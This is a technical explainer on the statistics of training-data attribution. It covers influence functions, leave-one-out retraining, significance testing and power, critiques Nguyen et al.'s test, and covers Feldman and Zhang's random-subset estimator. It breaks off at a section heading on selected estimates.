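# Statistical Validity and Uncertainty in Training-Data Attribution

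## What an influence estimate measures and how it can be wrong

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples, alone or in groups, change a machine-learning model's behaviour. The idea comes from statisticians in the 1970s, who studied how far a fitted regression line would move if one outlying point were removed. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern classifiers, and people now use it to find mislabelled data, trace a model's mistakes and choose training data. Measuring the effect exactly requires retraining the model without the examples in question, usually many times. Few people can afford this, so most influence scores are estimates of an effect that nobody has measured directly.

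Suppose a classifier trained on 50,000 labelled photographs gives a new photograph of a dog the label "fish". An engineer suspects that the error was caused by a murky training picture that shows both a dog and a fish and is labelled "fish". The new photograph is the query, the test input whose output the engineer wants to explain.

### Three choices behind the word "influence"

The influence of the murky picture is undefined until the engineer chooses which output to measure, what change to make to the training data, and how to handle differences between models trained on identical data. These choices define the estimand, the exact quantity that an estimate should approximate.

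The usual choice is leave-one-out influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define it as the loss on the query without the example minus the loss with it. Averaged over training runs, that is

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(q;\theta_{D\setminus z,\,\xi})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(q;\theta_{D,\,\xi})\big].$$

$L(q;\theta)$ is the loss on query $q$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and it rises as the model gives less probability to the right label. $D$ is the training set, and $D\setminus z$ is that set without example $z$. $\xi$ stands for everything random in a training run, chiefly the starting parameters and the order of the batches, all of which is fixed by a number called the seed. $\mathbb{E}_\xi$ is the average over all possible runs. A positive value means that the loss rises when the picture $z$ is removed, so the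 picture was helping. The engineer expects a negative value. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the other order, so readers have to check the sign convention in each paper.

Influence can be measured on outputs other than loss. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses the rise in predictive entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about the query, when a set of examples is left out of training. The murky picture could count as helpful by entropy but harmful by loss if it makes the classifier more confident of "fish".

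*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) represents changes to the training data as changes to weights. Each training example $i$ has a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training, and the query's output is a function $f_q(w)$ of all the weights. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and setting $w_i = 0$ removes example $i$. Leave-one-out influence is the effect of moving one weight from 1 to 0, gradient methods use the slope at 1, and removing a group sets many weights to 0 together. The effects measured in these three ways can differ a lot. If the training set holds ten near-copies of the murky picture, deleting one may do nothing while deleting all ten corrects the mistake. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' individual effects.

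Averaging over runs can also hide part of a training point's influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained models on a small one-dimensional regression task and found that removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but sharply increased the spread of predictions between runs. Which point an engineer would call the most influential depends on whether they care about the typical model or about repeatability.

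### Three routes to an estimate

The direct way to measure a picture's influence is to train models with and without it and compare them. Doing this for all 50,000 pictures takes 50,001 models even with a single run each, and one run is rarely enough. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating one example's effect with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes a number of models that grows as $1/\sigma^2$. *LoRIF* (2026) includes a leave-one-out check on a training set of just 1,024 text sequences, which took 2,550 training runs for 50 removed examples and 50 seeds. A variant that needs less compute trains models on random subsets and compares those that included the picture with those that did not, so every run carries some information about every picture.

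Surrogate regression also starts from models trained on random subsets, but then fits a simple model, usually linear, that predicts the query's output from the list of examples in the subset. This fitted model is called a datamodel, and its coefficient on the murky picture is that picture's score. A linear datamodel adds up separate contributions, so it leaves out interactions between examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that quite different functions of the training subset can share the same individual scores, and therefore the same additive predictions.

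Gradient formulas avoid retraining by using one trained model, or a handful, to calculate how the parameters would have shifted if an example had counted for slightly less. Some do this step by step over the recorded training run. The best-known, the influence function, uses only the final model.

### The influence-function formula

Koh and Liang's formula, written for the removal of one example $z$ out of $n$, is

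$$L(q;\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(q;\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(q;\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z;\hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the set of parameters that minimises the average training loss, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ is the minimiser without $z$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z;\hat\theta)$ lists how fast the loss on $z$ changes as each parameter changes, which gives the push that $z$ exerted on the model. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures curvature, or how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from $\hat\theta$. Multiplying by its inverse $H^{-1}$ converts the push into a change in the parameters. Multiplying by the transpose ($\top$) of the gradient on the query then converts that change into a single number, the change in the query's loss.

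The derivation starts by adding a small weight $\epsilon$ to $z$ in the training objective. The gradient of the objective must again be zero at the new minimum, and expanding that condition to first order around $\hat\theta$ gives a parameter shift of about $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z;\hat\theta)\,\epsilon$. Deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the chain rule gives the effect of the shift on the query. Many papers print only the formula for adding weight, which has a minus sign and no $1/n$. In that version a positive score marks a harmful example, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains.

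The influence formula assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex (it has one lowest point) and that training reached the minimum. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty meets these assumptions, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for it. For a support vector machine, the formula considerably overestimated the changes, because the loss has a kink and its second derivatives don't reflect how close an example is to that kink. Neural networks also violate the assumptions. Their Hessian may have no usable inverse, so practitioners replace it with a better-behaved approximation $G$, the Gauss-Newton matrix, and add a constant $\lambda$, called damping, to its diagonal. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes on a small convolutional network, over the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence.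 However, they measured the actual changes by restarting training from the already trained parameters, which is a different experiment from training from scratch.

### Five sources of error

That difference is a case of the wrong estimand, where an estimate may be accurate for a quantity other than the one its user has in mind. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three of them come from comparing different quantities. The formula assumes a restart from the trained model, while retraining begins from scratch. Damping adds a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. And if the original training stopped early, some of the change on retraining comes from training for longer. The other two parts, the first-order expansion and the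 inexact matrix inversion, are approximation errors, and in most of the networks Bae and colleagues examined they were at least ten times smaller. So the influence function estimates fairly well how the trained classifier would change if it had to unlearn the murky picture while keeping its other predictions roughly the same. That may be enough for finding mislabelled pictures, but the engineer cannot learn from it what would have happened if the picture had never been in the dataset.

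An influence estimate can be inaccurate even when it targets the right quantity. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared formulas that follow the training run with the true effect of dropping an example from one training step and replaying everything else. The existing formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but most modern models train with a different update rule, AdamW. For the language model GPT-2, in the run with the lowest learning rate, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.480 with the formula for plain gradient descent and 0.842 with a corrected formula derived for AdamW. Most of the remaining error came from the first-order expansion, and it grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the example is dropped. On a small image network at a high learning rate, even the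 corrected formula reached a correlation of only 0.090.

Another source of error is training noise, the variation in the query's output between runs on the same data. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that for many pairs of training image and query, the leave-one-out effect varies between runs by more than its typical size. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the ratio of the variance due to the seed to the variance due to drawing a different random training subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, against 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. On CIFAR-10, a new seed typically changed the output more than a new subset did, even though a new subset replaces many images at once. Noise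 also affects the scores themselves, since a gradient formula gives different numbers when applied to models trained with different seeds.

Averaging over a finite number of subsets or runs leaves some of that variation in the result. If the engineer trains 25 models with the picture and 25 without, the difference in average loss still depends on which seeds were used. With random subsets, it also depends on which subsets were drawn, and adding more subsets does not make up for having too few seeds, or vice versa. Vary and colleagues show this for the linear datamodeling score, a correlation between predicted and retrained outputs. With a fixed number of seeds per subset, the score settles below its noise-free value no matter how many subsets are added.

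The last source of error is selection. Suppose none of the 50,000 pictures had any effect on the query and each score were independent bell-curve noise around zero. The largest score would typically be more than four standard deviations above zero and would look like a real effect. Even when some effects are real, the top of the list contains disproportionately many pictures whose noise raised their scores, so these scores tend to shrink when someone measures them again. The check in *LoRIF* avoids this by choosing the 50 examples to remove at random before computing any scores. Koh and Liang's comparisons covered the examples with the largest predicted influence, so they are evidence about the top of the ranking, not about a typical picture.

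More computation reduces some of these errors more than others. Extra seeds and subsets average out training noise and sampling error, but slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many runs. They don't correct a wrong estimand. Only a better calculation reduces approximation error. Zhu and Cangelosi compare two ways of handling the matrix inverse. LiSSA is iterative, so its truncation error shrinks with each step, whereas EK-FAC fits a simplified curvature matrix once and its error then stays fixed. Correcting for selection requires fresh runs on the chosen pictures or a statistical correction for the number of candidates.

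### Reading an uncertainty statement

Suppose the engineer trains 25 pairs of classifiers. In each pair, one classifier is trained with the murky picture and one without, and both use the same seed so that some of the randomness cancels. On average the query's loss is 0.020 lower without the picture, and the 25 differences have a standard deviation of 0.060. The *standard error* is the typical distance between such an average and the average over infinitely many pairs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs, here $0.060/\sqrt{25} = 0.012$.

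A 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, in this case from −0.045 to 0.005. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if the engineer repeated it many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average effect. This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with the picture being harmless, and equally compatible with it doing twice the estimated damage.

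The *p-value* for the same data is the probability that 25 pairs would show a difference of at least 0.020 in either direction if the picture had no average effect (the null hypothesis). That probability is about 11% ($p \approx 0.11$), which is above the customary 0.05 threshold for significance. This doesn't mean there is an 11% chance that the picture has no average effect, because the calculation assumes it has none.

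*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. If the true effect is 0.020, a test with 25 pairs and a threshold of 0.05 will detect it a little over a third of the time, while the same test with 100 pairs will detect it about nine times in ten. A large p-value from a test with low power is therefore very weak evidence that there is no effect.

Testing every picture can produce a high *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 pictures matter and the test catches 90% of them, or 450. At a threshold of 0.05, it will also flag about 2,475 of the 49,500 that don't matter, so about 85% of the reported pictures will be false alarms even if every p-value is valid.

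None of these quantities accounts for a source of error that the procedure held fixed. Nguyen and colleagues tested leave-one-out effects in a small network trained on 150 handwritten digits. The average p-value was 0.331 when each run had different starting parameters, and 0.025 when all runs shared one starting point and only the batch order varied. The lower value is stronger evidence only about models that share that starting point. Similarly, if the engineer computes the influence function on twenty separately seeded classifiers and puts an interval around the mean, the interval reflects only variation from the seed. Adding classifiers will narrow it around the formula's own average, even if that average differs from the leave-one-out effect.

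## Repeated leave-one-out retraining: a significance test for single examples

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) developed a significance test that compares models trained with and without an example, and applied it to every pair of training and test images in two small datasets. Earlier work had mostly noted that influence scores were unstable, without testing individual effects against the noise.

### Early reports of instability

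The early warnings came from people checking gradient formulas. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence-function scores with retraining on networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and a network small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 when they trained it without. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

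Those drops in correlation must come from the formula, not from training noise. Basu and colleagues used the whole dataset at every training step, so there was no batch order to vary, and they measured the actual effects by continuing from the already trained parameters. On ImageNet, however, a dataset of over a million photographs, they found that even leave-one-out retraining gave noisy and inaccurate values, partly because of how the model trained and converged. A poor match there could therefore mean that the formula is bad, that the retrained values are noisy, or both.

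Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, revisited these experiments. They started with models that satisfy the formula's convexity assumption and examined the metrics and procedures used to validate influence functions. Karthikeyan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), studied the effect of the random seed. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the paper found that attribution scores are sensitive to the starting parameters and recommended averaging the scores over runs. Nguyen and colleagues thought this didn't go far enough, because an average is hard to trust without knowing the variance around it.

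### Influence as a random variable

Most definitions of influence leave the random seed implicit. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that the seed can change an example's influence significantly, but they treat it as fixed to keep their notation readable. Nguyen and colleagues treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. In Bayesian terms, this distribution is a posterior, which describes how plausible each model is given the data. Removing an example changes the distribution, and the example's influence is the difference in the query's loss between a model drawn from the new distribution and one drawn from the old. Influence is therefore a random variable with a mean and a variance. The significance test needs only repeated training runs, so it doesn't depend on the Bayesian interpretation.

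They used 150 training images from three classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 500 from CIFAR-10. With 900 test images for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, that makes 135,000 and 250,000 training-test pairs. They trained a small convolutional network ten times on each training set, complete or with one image removed, and saved a checkpoint of the model after each of the last five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). This gave $T = 50$ checkpoints trained with each image and 50 trained without it. It took 1,510 training runs for MNIST and 5,010 for CIFAR-10.

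Let $a_t$ be the query's loss in checkpoint $t$ without the image and $b_t$ the loss in checkpoint $t$ with it. The estimated influence is the difference of the averages, $\bar d = \bar a - \bar b$. Nguyen and colleagues measure the noise over all pairings of a model from one group with a model from the other, and then compute a t-statistic:

$$V = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t,\,t'}\big(a_t - b_{t'} - \bar d\,\big)^2, \qquad |t| = \frac{|\bar d|}{\sqrt{V/T^2}}.$$

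They replace the first $1/T^2$ in the t-statistic with $1/(T^2-1)$, which makes almost no difference. A large $|t|$ gives a small p-value. They ran the test with different starting parameters in each run, and again with the same starting parameters, varying only the batch order.

### What the experiment found

Nguyen and colleagues also tested four cheaper scores. "Extra step" is the change in the query's loss when the trained model takes one more training step on the image. Grad-Dot multiplies the gradients of the training image and the query together, and Grad-Cos does the same after scaling both gradients to length one. The fourth is the influence function. These are the average p-values over all pairs:

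| Data | What varies | Leave-one-out | Extra step | Influence function | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 150 images | Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.254 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, 150 images | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | Starting parameters | 0.692 | 0.437 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.296 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

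Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the starting parameters contribute more noise than batch order. The CIFAR-10 figure for batch order is uncertain, because their appendix gives 0.623 for what looks like the same experiment. They found some pairs with low p-values in every experiment with a convolutional network, and they recommend judging attribution methods only on such pairs. Anyone who follows this advice should confirm the chosen pairs with fresh runs, because many pairs with no effect will also have low p-values.

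Larger models gave larger p-values. When only the batch order varied, the mean p-value on the digits was 0.786 for a vision transformer (a larger image model) and 0.025 for the small network. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's complexity. But they started the transformer from pretrained parameters and trained only small added layers, and it classified 89% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 36% for the small network. A pretrained model may depend less on any one of the 500 training images, and a smaller effect raises the p-value just as more noise does.

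The evidence that an extra convolutional layer makes influence less stable is even weaker. In their main results, Nguyen and colleagues report averages on the digits of 0.370 for the deeper network and 0.025 for the shallower one, and label both as batch-order experiments. In the appendix, however, they list the 0.370 under varying starting parameters, where the shallower network averaged 0.331. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-10 are 0.687 and 0.692. If the appendix is right, the extra layer made almost no difference.

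The size of the training set had no consistent effect either. With varying starting parameters, the average for the digits was 0.058 with 30 training images, 0.714 with 90 and 0.331 with 150. With all 60,000 MNIST images, the average over a sample of 1,000 pairs was 0.761.

None of the scores that need less computation matched the retraining results. On the digits, when the starting parameters varied, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between any method's average score and the average leave-one-out effect. The influence function and the two gradient scores did correlate with the effect of an extra training step, which changes the trained model only slightly. This fits Bae and colleagues' finding that influence functions estimate a different quantity from the effect of retraining. But noise would also lower the correlations. If each measured effect is a real effect plus independent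 noise, even a perfect estimator's correlation with the measurements can't exceed the square root of the share of their variance that comes from real effects. When that share is 10%, the maximum correlation is about 0.32. With only ten runs per training set, a missing correlation is weak evidence that a method is wrong.

Low p-values for a score that takes little compute are not evidence that the score is correct. They show only that the score's average across models is unlikely to be zero. Nguyen and colleagues call Grad-Cos overconfident because its p-values averaged 0.003 on the digits, while those from retraining averaged 0.331.

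Instability also matters for finding mislabelled data. Nguyen and colleagues mislabelled some training images, then ranked all the training images by each image's influence on its own loss. The share of mislabelled images near the top of the ranking varied widely from one trained model to another.

### A standard error that is too small

The test has problems that affect how to read all of these p-values. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they follow from its printed formulas and its appendix.

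Multiplying out the double sum shows that $V$ is the variance of the losses without the image plus the variance of the losses with it. If the two groups each contain $T$ independent models, the variance of the difference between their averages is $V/T$. Nguyen and colleagues divide by $T^2$, which would be correct if the 2,500 pairings were independent, but they reuse the same 100 models, and each model appears in 50 pairings. Dividing by 2,500 instead of 50 makes the standard error about seven times too small ($\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$).

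The 50 models in each group aren't independent either, because five of them come from each run. If two checkpoints of the same run have losses with correlation $r$, the 50 checkpoints carry as much information as $50/(1+4r)$ separate runs. That is about 12 runs when $r = 0.8$ and 10 when the checkpoints are identical, in which case the standard error is almost sixteen times too small. Nguyen and colleagues report in the appendix that p-values fell as they added checkpoints, and interpreted this as a gain in stability. Under their formula, p-values would fall even if the added checkpoints were exact copies, because the standard error shrinks fivefold as $T$ goes from 10 to 50.

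If the two groups used different seeds, these errors would cause many false positives. For a pair with no effect, the test would give $p < 0.05$ about 78% of the time if all the checkpoints were independent, and about 90% if each run's five checkpoints were identical.

### Why the average p-value exceeds one half

The reported p-values are much too high for that to be the whole story. When there is no effect, a valid test gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5, and real effects only bring the average down. For a test whose standard error is wrong, the average under no effect is approximately

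$$\bar p \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{standard error used}}{\text{true standard error}}\right).$$

This average equals 0.5 when the two standard errors agree. If the standard error were seven to sixteen times too small, the average should be between 0.04 and 0.09. For CIFAR-10 with varying starting parameters, it was 0.692, which would require a standard error about 1.9 times too large.

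Shared seeds are the most likely explanation. Nguyen and colleagues trained each set of starting parameters both with and without the image, removing it by setting its weight in the loss to zero. Two runs that share a seed can then stay close together throughout training. A seed that gives an unusually high loss with the image probably gives a high loss without it too, so the difference between the two losses varies much less than either loss. The formula does not account for this because it does not pair runs by seed.

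Suppose an engineer trains four pairs of classifiers to test the murky dog-and-fish picture, using one seed per pair:

| Seed | Loss with the picture | Loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.71 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.02 |

Removing the picture lowers the loss every time. An unpaired t-test compares the average difference of 0.015 with the large spread within each column and gives $p \approx 0.87$. A paired test uses only the last column and gives $p \approx 0.014$. The formula of Nguyen and colleagues gives $p \approx 0.7$ because its standard error is too small for separate seeds but still far too large for these matched seeds.

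If none of the 500 images had an effect, correlation between paired runs could still explain the CIFAR-10 average p-value of 0.692. An ordinary unpaired test would give that average at a correlation of about 0.72, but with the additional division by $T$, the correlation would have to be between about 0.994 and 0.999. A correlation that high is possible when two short training runs differ by one image in 500, but the paper doesn't report the correlation.

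The p-values above 0.5 could have other explanations. Nguyen and colleagues also describe the test as checking whether the absolute effect is significantly greater than the noise. That is stricter than requiring a nonzero average effect, and if their code imposed it, such p-values would be unsurprising. Chance could also contribute, because the test compares every removed image with the same ten runs on the full data, so one unlucky set of ten shifts thousands of p-values together. But when the starting parameters varied, the average p-value was above 0.5 for all six sizes of CIFAR-10 training set they tried, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

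The average p-values are therefore a poor guide to how many images matter. The 0.692 may come from a test that misses steady effects. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from the 0.025 for batch order on the digits that almost every training image consistently affects every test image. They may be right, but if the paired runs were only weakly correlated, the formula would give an average nearly that low on pure noise.

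The engineer can repair the test without new training runs. For each seed, the engineer averages the loss over the five checkpoints trained with the image, does the same for the five trained without it, and subtracts one average from the other. This gives ten differences, one per seed, for a paired t-test. The average difference must be at least 2.26 standard errors from zero to reach the 0.05 level.

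### How many runs a test needs

Even a valid test with ten runs per group has little chance of detecting a small effect. Suppose the query's loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$, and removing an image changes the average loss by $\delta = 0.01$. To detect this 80% of the time at the 5% level, an unpaired test needs

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{2 \times 0.01 \times 7.85}{0.0001} = 1{,}570$$

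runs in each group, or 3,140 in total. The 1.96 sets the 5% threshold and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. With ten runs per group, the power is below 6%, hardly better than the 5% rate of false alarms. An effect would have to be about 0.13, thirteen times as large, for ten runs per group to detect it 80% of the time.

If the engineer tests 500 images and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the simplest correction lowers the significance threshold for each image to 0.0001. The unpaired test then needs nearly 4,500 runs per group.

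Pairing runs by seed can greatly reduce these numbers. If the losses of paired runs have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so the number of pairs needed is about $n(1-\rho)$. At the 5% level, the 1,570 runs per group become 785 pairs when $\rho = 0.5$, 157 when $\rho = 0.9$, and fewer than 20 when $\rho = 0.99$. Pairing removes only the noise that both runs share. It doesn't change the estimand, because the average difference between paired runs equals the difference between the two groups' averages.

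How much noise paired runs share depends on the training procedure. Setting an image's weight to zero leaves every other image in its original batch. Deleting the image from the file before shuffling can change every batch, and then the same seed no longer produces matching runs. Long training can also make a small difference grow until the paired runs have little in common. The engineer can check how much noise the runs share with a pilot of perhaps 20 pairs, and use the spread of their differences to plan the main experiment.

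The usual reply to the instability studies is that training noise averages out, so hundreds of runs can reveal effects that ten runs can't. The power calculation supports this for any nonzero average effect. But the noise still matters to someone with a single trained model, because that model's loss on the query may be far from the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider both the average effect and the noise by asking how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the dataset. f-INE, another later method, builds a hypothesis test into the definition of influence.

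Compute remains the main obstacle to testing examples one at a time. Even with a correlation of 0.9 and no correction for multiple testing, checking all 500 CIFAR-10 images for an effect of 0.01 would take about 79,000 training runs. All but 157 of those runs would each be used to test only one image.

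## Retraining on random subsets: influence as a difference in means

If each model trains on a random subset of the dataset, every run helps estimate the effect of every training image. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this approach to estimate the effect of each training image on each test image in three datasets. They calculated that leave-one-out retraining on 50,000 images would take millions of runs, even for a standard error as large as 0.1. Training on random subsets took 2,000 to 4,000 runs per dataset.

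### What Feldman and Zhang did

Neural networks often fit training labels that they could not have predicted from the rest of the dataset, such as those of odd or mislabelled images. Feldman had earlier proposed that they do so because many kinds of image are so rare that the training set may hold only one example, and memorising it lets the network classify similar test images correctly. If he was right, there should be many pairs in which one training image makes a large difference to how the network classifies one test image.

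To find such pairs, Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a random 70% of the training images. The estimated influence of training image $z$ on test image $q$ is a difference in accuracy:

$$\hat\tau = \big(\text{share correct on } q \text{ among models trained with } z\big) - \big(\text{share correct on } q \text{ among models trained without } z\big).$$

A positive value means $z$ helps. They measured memorisation with the same formula, using $z$ itself as the query, because a network that has memorised $z$ classifies it correctly only after training on it. They then selected pairs of images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the other image.

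| Dataset | Models | Selected pairs | Test images in these pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 1,015 | 888 | 774 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 1,641 | 1,462 | 1,298 |

Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in the same session. More than 80% of the selected pairs had lower influences, and most of these showed visibly similar objects in unrelated photographs.

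### A randomised experiment on training runs

In a drug trial, patients are randomly assigned to receive the drug or not, so the two groups differ in other ways only by chance. In Feldman and Zhang's method, the training runs correspond to the patients, and including the image corresponds to giving the drug. The same 2,000 runs serve as a separate trial for each training image, since each image divides them into the runs that included it and the runs that didn't.

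Suppose every example enters a training subset independently with inclusion probability $p$. Let $R$ be the random subset of the other examples and $Y(R)$ the output on the query after training on $R$. Knowing whether $z$ is in the subset gives no information about $R$ or the seed $\xi$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid z \text{ included}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid z \text{ excluded}] = \mathbb{E}_{R,\xi}\big[Y(R\cup\{z\}) - Y(R)\big] = \tau(p).$$

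The difference in means is therefore unbiased for $\tau(p)$, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals $\tau(p)$. The argument needs no assumption about how training examples interact. Jerzy Neyman used the same argument for randomised trials in 1923, as *Neymanian inference in randomized experiments* (Chattopadhyay and Imbens, 2024) explains.

Feldman and Zhang fixed the size of the subsets, so a subset without $z$ contains one more of the other images than a subset with it. Their method therefore estimates the influence of $z$ minus the influence of an average image. The difference hardly matters in CIFAR-100, where going from 70% of the data to all of it raised test accuracy from 72.3% to about 76.1%, or roughly 0.00025 percentage points per added image.

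The gap between $\tau(p)$ and leave-one-out influence can be much larger. Leave-one-out influence measures the effect of adding $z$ to all the other examples, which corresponds to $p = 1$. Suppose the murky dog-and-fish picture has one near-copy, and either is enough to cause the mistake. Its leave-one-out influence is zero because the copy remains. With $p = 0.7$, the copy is missing from 30% of the subsets, so $\tau(0.7)$ is 30% of the full effect. If a picture matters only when one particular other picture is present, $\tau(0.7)$ is 70% of its leave-one-out influence.

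Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise, because larger subsets bring the estimand closer to leave-one-out influence but leave fewer models trained without each image. Feldman and Zhang describe the estimates as "essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences". That can hold only where copies and interactions matter little, and they note that CIFAR-100 has numerous near-duplicates.

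Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that made training 720 times faster. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each image, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This found 38 images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 with full retraining. They conclude that most memorisation happens before the last layer. Every image had already shaped the representation, so even models whose last layer was retrained without an image had learned from it. To estimate influence, images must be randomly included in or excluded from the whole of training.

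### The standard error

With $m$ models, about $mp$ include the image and $m(1-p)$ exclude it. If the output has standard deviation $s$ within each group, the variance of the difference in means is approximately

$$\frac{s^2}{mp} + \frac{s^2}{m(1-p)} = \frac{s^2}{m\,p(1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}}.$$

For a right-or-wrong output, $s$ is largest, at 0.5, when the models are right half the time. With $m = 2{,}000$ and $p = 0.7$, the worst-case standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{420} \approx 0.024$. With 4,000 models it is 0.017. If the models classify the query correctly 95% of the time, $s$ is 0.22 and 2,000 models give a standard error of 0.011. Raising $p$ to 0.99 would increase the worst case to 0.112, because only about 20 of the 2,000 models would then lack the image.

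Here $s$ includes both training noise and the effect of which other images are in the subset. The formula accounts for both if each model has a fresh subset and a fresh seed. An engineer who trains five models on each subset should first average their five outputs, then use the number of subsets as $m$.

Neyman's variance formula has a third term, which lowers the variance when the treatment affects some units more than others. Nobody can estimate this term, because no unit is observed both with and without the treatment. Chattopadhyay and Imbens explain that leaving it out makes the standard error too large on average. The term matters when the units are a fixed group, such as a group of patients, but training runs are random draws from an unlimited supply, so the two-term formula is correct for them.

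Feldman and Zhang prove a looser bound on the typical error: 0.049 for 2,000 models and $p = 0.7$, twice the worst case above. Their bound is larger because the proof takes conservative steps and analyzes a version of the method that trains a separate batch of models for each of the two averages.

Suppose the engineer trains 2,000 classifiers. Of the 1,400 that include the murky picture, 700 (50%) classify the new photograph correctly, and of the 600 that exclude it, 336 (56%) do. The estimated influence is −0.06, with a standard error of 0.024 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.108 to −0.012. The p-value is about 0.013. These figures are valid if the engineer suspected this picture before looking at any scores.

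### Half a billion comparisons

Feldman and Zhang searched across many pairs of training and test images, so a significance test has to correct for the number of pairs. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, which makes $5\times10^8$ pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, so each pair needs a p-value below $10^{-10}$, or an estimate about 6.5 standard errors from zero. With 2,000 models, the standard error is 0.024, so the estimate must be at least $6.5 \times 0.024 \approx 0.16$ in absolute value. The correction is valid however strongly the estimates are correlated, which matters because the same models produce all of them.

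This bar is very close to the paper's threshold of 0.15, but Feldman and Zhang chose that threshold by checking whether the selection could be repeated, not by a significance test. Their CIFAR-100 results also used 4,000 models, which lowers the bar. Comparing only images of the same class lowers it too, because the classes were known in advance. The calculations below use the worst-case $s$ of 0.5. The bell-curve approximation can be poor for such tiny probabilities, so the last column instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any output between 0 and 1.

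| Comparison | Models | Pairs | Bar, bell curve | Bar, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, all pairs | 2,000 | $5\times10^8$ | 0.158 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-100, all pairs | 4,000 | $5\times10^8$ | 0.112 | 0.119 |
| CIFAR-100, same class | 4,000 | $5\times10^6$ | 0.099 | 0.107 |
| ImageNet, same class | 2,000 | $6.4\times10^7$ | 0.150 | 0.161 |

The threshold of 0.15 is well above the bar for CIFAR-100, so it is very unlikely that any of the 1,015 pairs is pure noise. For ImageNet the threshold is about level with the bar, but false pairs should still be rare because most queries have an $s$ well below 0.5. An engineer who wants a longer list can control the false discovery rate instead, or reduce $s$ by adjusting for the other images with a regression.

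### Why selected estimates are too large

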